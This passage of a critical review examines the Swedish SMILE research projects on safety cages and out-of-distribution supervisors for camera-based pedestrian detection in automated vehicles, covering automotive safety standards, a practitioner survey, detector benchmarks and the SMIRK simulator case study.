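Borg and colleagues did not believe in "quick fixes" to ISO 26262, and predicted that closing the gap between the standard and machine learning would probably take new standards rather than incremental updates. They cited Salay and colleagues on the size of the gap. But the 2017 version of that analysis recommends changes to ISO 26262 itself, such as a broader definition of a hazard and specifications for training sets. Borg's team knew SOTIF was coming but had not seen its contents.

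The forecast was about half right. ISO published separate documents, and the second edition of ISO 26262 alone was not enough for learned components. But ISO still presents ISO/PAS 8800 as a framework that "tailors or extends" ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and its draft includes an annex that adapts Parts 4 and 6 of ISO 26262 to machine learning. A manufacturer building a camera-based pedestrian detector now has to work with all three documents.

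Werling and colleagues complain that this duplicates work and leaves gaps in responsibility where the standards meet. Abbaspour and colleagues show that engineers can miss hazards if they stop after the ISO 26262 analysis. They examined a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. In their ISO 26262 analysis, they gave unintended activation only the basic QM rating because the driver remains responsible for the car. In their SOTIF analysis, they still found a hazard that could cause severe injuries, because the perception system could wrongly classify a road as suitable and the driver might let go of the wheel.

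The standards are also still changing. Borg, Bui and colleagues found in *Public Report SMILE III* that the first edition of SOTIF covered what engineers should do but not how to do it. ISO/PAS 8800 has been marked for revision since 10 February 2026. Under the six-year rule that Henriksson and colleagues describe, ISO must turn it into a full standard by December 2030 or withdraw it.

### The survey of 49 practitioners

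The web survey ran from 1 July to 31 August 2017 and drew 49 responses. Borg and colleagues used convenience sampling, taking whoever was willing to answer. They invited people from the project's wider network and advertised in LinkedIn groups on safety-critical systems. Twenty respondents worked mainly in the automotive industry and 14 in aerospace. Most of the others worked in the process industry, railways, and government or defence. Thirty-eight respondents worked mainly in Europe.

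None of the engineers considered themselves an expert in machine learning. Sixteen could build machine learning systems, alone or with guidance, 25 had a basic understanding, and eight had no knowledge. They could better judge what a safety engineer needs than whether a particular technique would work on a deep network.

| Question | Answer | Respondents (of 49) |
|---|---|---|
| Will machine learning in safety-critical applications be important to your organisation? | Agree or strongly agree | 29 |
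| Does your organisation find it particularly difficult to verify and validate? | Agree or strongly agree | 29 |
| Is your organisation well prepared? | Agree or strongly agree | 10 |
| How important a challenge is robustness? | Extremely important | 29 |
| How promising are simulated test cases? | Extremely promising | 18 |

Respondents considered all seven challenges important, but robustness stood out. They rated adversarial attacks lowest, by a small margin. Among the solutions, they rated simulated test cases highest, probabilistic methods lowest and process guidelines second lowest.

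The 49 respondents were not a random sample, so people already interested in the problem may have been more likely to answer. Even with a random sample, 29 answers out of 49 would only put the true share between roughly 45 and 73 per cent. The ratings also combine all industries, although the review's question about challenges concerns cars, and the 20 automotive respondents may have answered differently from the rest.

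Borg and colleagues also used Spearman's rank correlation to look for pairs of answers that were correlated. This method replaces each person's ratings with ranks and measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. The highest value they report is 0.91, between the ratings for state-space explosion and transparency. If a respondent considered one of these challenges more important than other respondents did, they nearly always felt the same about the other.

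"Safely Entering the Deep" interprets the correlation between respondents' ratings of transparency and state-space explosion as a sign of how closely the two problems are connected in large networks. That may be true, but the correlation is between opinions. It also doesn't show that respondents found either challenge important. If everyone had rated transparency exactly one step below state-space explosion, the correlation would be 1 even if most of the ratings were low.

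A third factor could also lie behind both ratings. Machine learning proficiency is a candidate, as it had correlations of 0.54 with the rating for state-space explosion and 0.61 with the one for transparency. The usual formula for removing the influence of a third variable gives

(0.91 − 0.54 × 0.61) / √((1 − 0.54²)(1 − 0.61²)) ≈ 0.87

so proficiency explains little of the connection. Other explanations remain possible. Some respondents may have seen the two unfamiliar terms as much the same thing.

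The weaker correlations are less reliable. The survey had about 16 rated items, which makes about 120 possible pairs, and with 49 people a few pairs would pass the team's threshold of 0.3 by chance. Some of the results are also hard to check because the paper gives the same question number to different items. "Q4", for example, refers to both a respondent's proficiency and an organisation's preparedness.

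### Did researchers and practitioners disagree?

Borg and colleagues contrast academic priorities with industry's emphasis on robustness, although robustness came second in their own literature counts. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that academia and industry "share a common view" on which challenges matter.

Those counts are also not directly comparable with the survey, in which respondents judged how important each problem seemed. If they too understood robustness as "something you can trust", that would help explain why so many rated it highly. Borg and colleagues recognise this ambiguity and call for a study of what the car industry means by the word.

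The survey also asked for comments on the finding that published solutions mostly addressed transparency and state-space explosion. Of the sixteen people who replied, eight said it did not match their expectations, seven agreed and one did neither. Some who disagreed considered robustness or requirements more important, or pointed to uncertain sensor data. An automotive researcher who agreed argued that the huge number of possible inputs prevents thorough testing, and that poor transparency also makes the system hard to analyse. The replies do not suggest a clear split between the two groups.

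The evidence that practitioners and researchers disagree about solutions is somewhat stronger. Practitioners preferred simulated tests, and simulation was also a major theme of the workshops, but the literature search had found few papers on testing.

The workshop participants strongly encouraged the team to pursue safety cages. The review also cites the survey in support of safety cages, but it provides very little, because they were not among the five kinds of solution that respondents rated. The closest thing to an endorsement came from an automotive architect, who wrote in a free-text answer that he or she doubted state-space explosion would be the main challenge, because self-driving cars would have to stay within "guard rails".

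The ratings might even count against the proposed cage. A cage that rejects images when the network is too uncertain relies on estimates of uncertainty, and the review's definition of probabilistic methods includes "uncertainty calculation". An important part of the cage would then belong to the category that practitioners found least promising. This is an inference that Borg and colleagues do not discuss. Respondents may have been thinking of proving statistically that a network is safe before it goes on the road, which is much harder than deciding when a car should stop relying on it.

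## Building and testing the safety cage that the review recommended

In the design that Borg and colleagues recommended, a supervisor watches the images that go into the network:

1. The camera image goes to both the network and the supervisor.
2. The supervisor gives the image an anomaly score, which should be higher the less the image resembles the training data.
3. The supervisor compares the score with a threshold that engineers have set in advance.
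4. If the score is below the threshold, the car uses the network's output. If it is above, the car switches to a "safe track", which is conventional software without any machine learning.

The parts of this design came from earlier work. In 2011, Heckemann and colleagues proposed a safety cage for cars that monitors sensor input and steps in when the car is about to leave the conditions considered safe, for example by making an emergency stop. Adler and colleagues proposed "safety supervisors" tailored to the most critical combinations of behaviour and situation. They warned that different malfunctions may need different supervisors, so one cage might not be enough.

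The strategy of making sure that failures are safe came from Varshney. He and his colleagues also studied classifiers that can withhold a prediction. They found that such a classifier has to do so when an image falls close to the boundary between two categories, and also when it was trained on too few similar examples, because it may then give a wrong answer with high confidence.

Borg and colleagues chose the cage for three reasons. The workshop participants had strongly encouraged it, car makers already used the concept in physical vehicles (which should make a safety case feasible), and neural networks seemed able to recognise unfamiliar input. The team had not yet tested that last prediction.

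### Who supervises the supervisor?

Heckemann and colleagues also argued that, for certification, engineers can divide the safety requirement between the cage and a complex control function if the cage duplicates the function's safety role. The comparatively simple cage then carries the strict ASIL, and the complex function needs only ordinary quality management.

This would be attractive for a deep network, which engineers cannot inspect in the usual way. But it works only if the cage is simple and fails independently of the network. A rule that limits a car's speed could meet both conditions. A detector of unfamiliar camera images is much harder to keep simple, and the supervisors the SMILE projects tested were either neural networks or relied on the outputs of the network they supervised.

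Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, called this a "catch-22" and asked whether it helps to monitor one learned component with another. They answered that safety engineering commonly uses redundancy, such as two independently built components that do similar work. This answer is fair but incomplete, because, as with redundant sensors, someone has to show that the two do not fail together, and the supervisor still needs its own safety argument.

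### SMILE II: can a supervisor recognise unfamiliar images?

The second project ran from 2017 to 2019 and began with the simplest supervisor available. A classifier usually ends with a step called softmax, which turns its raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. The anomaly score is

A(x) = 1 − max pᵢ(x)

where pᵢ(x) is the probability that the network gives to category i for image x. If the network gives "car" 0.90, the score is 0.10. If its best guess gets only 0.40, the score is 0.60. The method assumes that a network will be unsure about images unlike those it has learned from.

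Henriksson and colleagues tried this on VGG16, a well-known image network, which they trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. The network classified 91.9 per cent of the test images correctly. They then mixed the 10,000 test images with 10,000 Tiny ImageNet images that the supervisor was supposed to reject.

They summarised the result as the area under a curve that plots the share of unfamiliar images caught against the share of familiar images wrongly rejected, at every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a random familiar one. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

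The area was fairly high, at 0.857, but with the threshold set to reject 5 per cent of familiar images, the supervisor caught only 28.4 per cent of the unfamiliar ones, so about 7,160 of the 10,000 got through. Even 5 per cent is a lot of false alarms for a car, because at ten images a second the supervisor would reject a familiar one every two seconds on average. To restore the network's original accuracy on the mixed set, the supervisor had to reject more than three quarters of all the images.

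The test was somewhat unfair, because Tiny ImageNet also contains animals and vehicles, some in the same categories as CIFAR-10. Still, some of the network's most confident answers were wrong, and no threshold on this score can remove those errors without removing everything else.

A different supervisor, a variational autoencoder, did much better on simulated driving. This kind of network learns to compress and reconstruct its training images and can estimate how likely a new image is. Henriksson and colleagues trained the supervisor on more than 7,500 images of a sunny motorway. It then perfectly separated ordinary motorway images from images with added fog and from city scenes, with an area of 1 in both cases.

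These were easy cases, however, because fog and city streets change almost the whole image. The test also had no perception network, so it could not show whether a car would have misread the rejected images.

### When the supervisor gets it backwards

Detectors with similar areas can also perform very differently. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks*, compared the softmax score with OpenMax, which checks whether the network's outputs follow the usual pattern for the category it has chosen. On one version of VGG16, both had an area of about 0.81. But at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the softmax score caught 21 per cent of the unfamiliar images and OpenMax caught none, perhaps because many familiar and unfamiliar images shared the highest score.

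In an extended comparison, Henriksson and colleagues added a third supervisor, ODIN, which makes a small change to each image and rescales the network's outputs so that familiar and unfamiliar images become easier to tell apart. They tested the three on four networks, all trained on CIFAR-10. The unfamiliar images came from Tiny ImageNet, photographs of house numbers, and random noise. These are some of the areas, in per cent:

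| Network | Unfamiliar images | ODIN | OpenMax | Softmax score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | House numbers | 97.2 | 93.2 | 95.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | Random noise | 95.5 | 95.2 | 99.0 |
| VGG16 | House numbers | 88.2 | 85.4 | 89.3 |
| VGG16 | Random noise | 5.5 | 6.0 | 33.0 |

A value below 50 per cent means that the supervisor ranks the images the wrong way round. With ODIN on VGG16, a random noise image had only a 5.5 per cent chance of scoring as more anomalous than a real photograph. Henriksson and colleagues explain that the noise stimulated the network more strongly than its training images, so the network treated the noise as familiar.

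Reversing the score would raise the result on noise from 5.5 to 94.5 per cent, but lower the result on house numbers from 88.2 to 11.8 per cent. To choose the right direction, engineers would have to know in advance what kind of unfamiliar image was coming, which defeats the purpose of the supervisor.

The results were also unstable. Henriksson and colleagues saved each network at regular intervals during training and tested the supervisors on every version. Among versions whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, the area varied by up to 10 per cent on Tiny ImageNet and 20 per cent on house numbers. A car maker that retrains its network would therefore have to test the supervisor again, even if accuracy had hardly changed.

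### SMIRK, an emergency brake in a simulator

SMILE III (2020–2022) put a safety cage into a complete function. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, an open-source system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator, and states that nobody should use it in a real vehicle.

SMIRK operates on a rural road in clear daylight, with the car going no faster than 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar finds an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, a network called YOLOv5 checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, the cage checks the detection before the car brakes. The cage consists of an autoencoder and a few hand-written rules, for example that pedestrians cannot fly.

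The autoencoder compresses the picture of the detected object to 1,024 numbers and tries to rebuild it. The anomaly score is the mean squared error between the original picture x and the rebuilt one x′:

A(x) = (1/n) Σ (xₖ − x′ₖ)²

where n is the number of values in the picture. The cage rejects the object if the score is above 0.004. At first the team gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This worked for nightfall and heavy fog, as in SMILE II, but a single strange object made too little difference to the total error. The team then used only the area around the detected object. Even so, the scores were unreliable at close range, so the cage does not check objects less than 10 metres away.

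The cage acts only after YOLOv5 has reported a pedestrian, so it can cancel a braking command but cannot recover a pedestrian whom YOLOv5 has missed. The fallback is also much weaker than the safe track in the review, because SMIRK does not brake and leaves the driver in control. The team chose this because a driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian but has no chance to counteract sudden, unnecessary braking. Since this fallback depends on a driver, a driverless car would need a different one.

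### The safety case

Borg and colleagues built the safety case with AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. Its six stages cover the scope of the argument, the safety requirements, the data, the training, independent verification and deployment. Each stage ends with an argument and the evidence for it, and the whole process requires 34 documents, datasets and other items. Borg and colleagues believe they were the first to apply all of AMLAS without having helped to develop it.

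The central claim is that the pedestrian recognition component meets its safety requirements within SMIRK's limited world. To support it, the team wrote requirements for both the data and the network, and reviewers from the partner organisations formally inspected both sets. The simulator provided eight human figures, each in the same 616 scenarios, and five geometric shapes. The team trained YOLOv5 and the autoencoder on the same three figures. For verification, engineers from a company that had not helped develop the network used three figures that were not in the training data: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker.

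The two networks share their training data, which weakens the redundancy argument from 2019. Their designs and tasks differ, but neither was trained on cases missing from that data.

### Fewer false alarms, more missed pedestrians

The verification data included 158,066 images within 80 metres, the range most of the requirements cover. In the table, "misses" are images in which a pedestrian went undetected or the cage rejected the detection.

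| Measure within 80 m, unless stated | Limit | YOLOv5 alone | With the cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | – | 330 | 23 |
| Misses | – | 210 | 2,972 |
| Correct detections as a share of images | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses as a share of images, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

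Without the cage, the YOLOv5 detector failed the requirement on false positives. The cage removed 307 false positives, nearly all of them shapes that the detector had mistaken for people, but it also added 2,762 images with a missed pedestrian, about nine for each false positive removed.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK still met all its requirements. It did meet the limits in the table, but the last limit is looser than the requirement they wrote. The requirement was that 99 per cent of five-image sequences must have no more than one miss. SMIRK with its cage had two or more misses in 2.3 per cent of sequences, so it would fail that requirement.

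The extra misses also fell very unevenly. Over all distances, the figures were:

| Figure | Misses, YOLOv5 alone | Misses with the cage |
|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |
| Businesswoman | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |

The worker accounts for 92 per cent of the increase. Borg and colleagues label this group "male pedestrians" and do not explain the result. In their log of known errors, they discuss the child, whom the detector mostly missed at long distances, but not the worker.

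The worker's clothes may have been harder for the autoencoder to reconstruct. Gender is an unlikely cause, because the cage added only ten misses in an earlier test with another male figure, who wore business casual clothes. Unfamiliarity alone does not explain the difference either, because the autoencoder had not been trained on the woman or the child.

All the extra misses were within 50 metres. Since every figure appeared in the same scenarios, roughly 29,000 of the images at that range should show the worker. The cage's 2,546 extra misses would then be almost 9 per cent of those images, above the 7 per cent limit. Borg and colleagues checked the requirements separately for the child, whom they considered the most difficult case, and found that they were met. The same check on the worker would probably have failed. Road workers also spend more time on the road than most pedestrians, so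 they are a particularly bad group for a cage to reject.

The tests of the complete system went better. Borg and colleagues chose 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with geometric shapes, so that every pair of conditions, such as a fast car and a distant object, occurred at least once. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, including the four with the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. The car hit one at 11 km/h after braking from 40 km/h, and the other at almost its original speed of 58 km/h. SMIRK never braked for the shapes. Repeating all 38 scenarios with small random changes also gave satisfactory results.

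These tests support the claim that the parts work together, but they are too few to settle the problem with the worker. The shapes were also easy to tell from people, whereas a real car has to deal with bins, statues and pictures of people on the backs of buses. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator offers little variety of this kind, because it contains only what someone puts there.

### From German streets to other roads

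A later study tested a detector on real images. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, used three networks that assign every pixel to a category, such as road or person. All three had learned from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes mainly from German cities. The supervisor measured how far the network's output o for a pixel was from its typical output for that category:

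d = √((o − μ) S⁻¹ (o − μ)ᵀ)

Here μ is the average output for correctly classified training pixels, and S describes how those outputs vary together. This distance, called the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for some outputs varying more than others, which an ordinary distance does not.

The area under the curve was 0.88–0.89 on Cityscapes images that the networks had not trained on. It fell to 0.61–0.73 on American images and to 0.54–0.69 on images from Israel, where the lowest score was little better than guessing.

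Henriksson and colleagues also made up a requirement that the supervisor keep at least half the pixels while holding the risk of error to 15 per cent. It could keep at least 98 per cent of the pixels in the new Cityscapes images, but had to reject more than 99 per cent of those in the American images to meet the same risk limit. A car that rejected that many pixels would be using its fallback nearly all the time.

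Different cameras and camera angles contributed to the poor results, along with the change of country. The networks also did badly on a German collection from Audi that labels some objects in more detail. The test was generous in one respect, because the researchers could vary the threshold for each image, which a moving car could not do. The SMILE II and SMIRK results date from 2019 to 2022 and this study from 2024, so the exact figures describe detectors from those years.

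### SMILE IV: factory and delivery robots

The fourth project started in September 2023 and was due to end in November 2026. According to RISE's *SMILE IV*, the project adapts the safety architecture to transport robots in factories and delivery robots in public spaces. Its partners include Volvo Group, Halmstad University and Dyno Robotics. Its budget is SEK 14.46 million, nearly 29 times the grant for the first SMILE project.

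A safety cage may suit small robots better than cars. A factory is more controlled than a public road, so engineers can collect training images from the actual site. A small robot can also probably stop safely in more situations than a car on a motorway, which would make unnecessary rejections less dangerous. The delivery robots are a harder case for the cage because they will meet people in many kinds of clothing.
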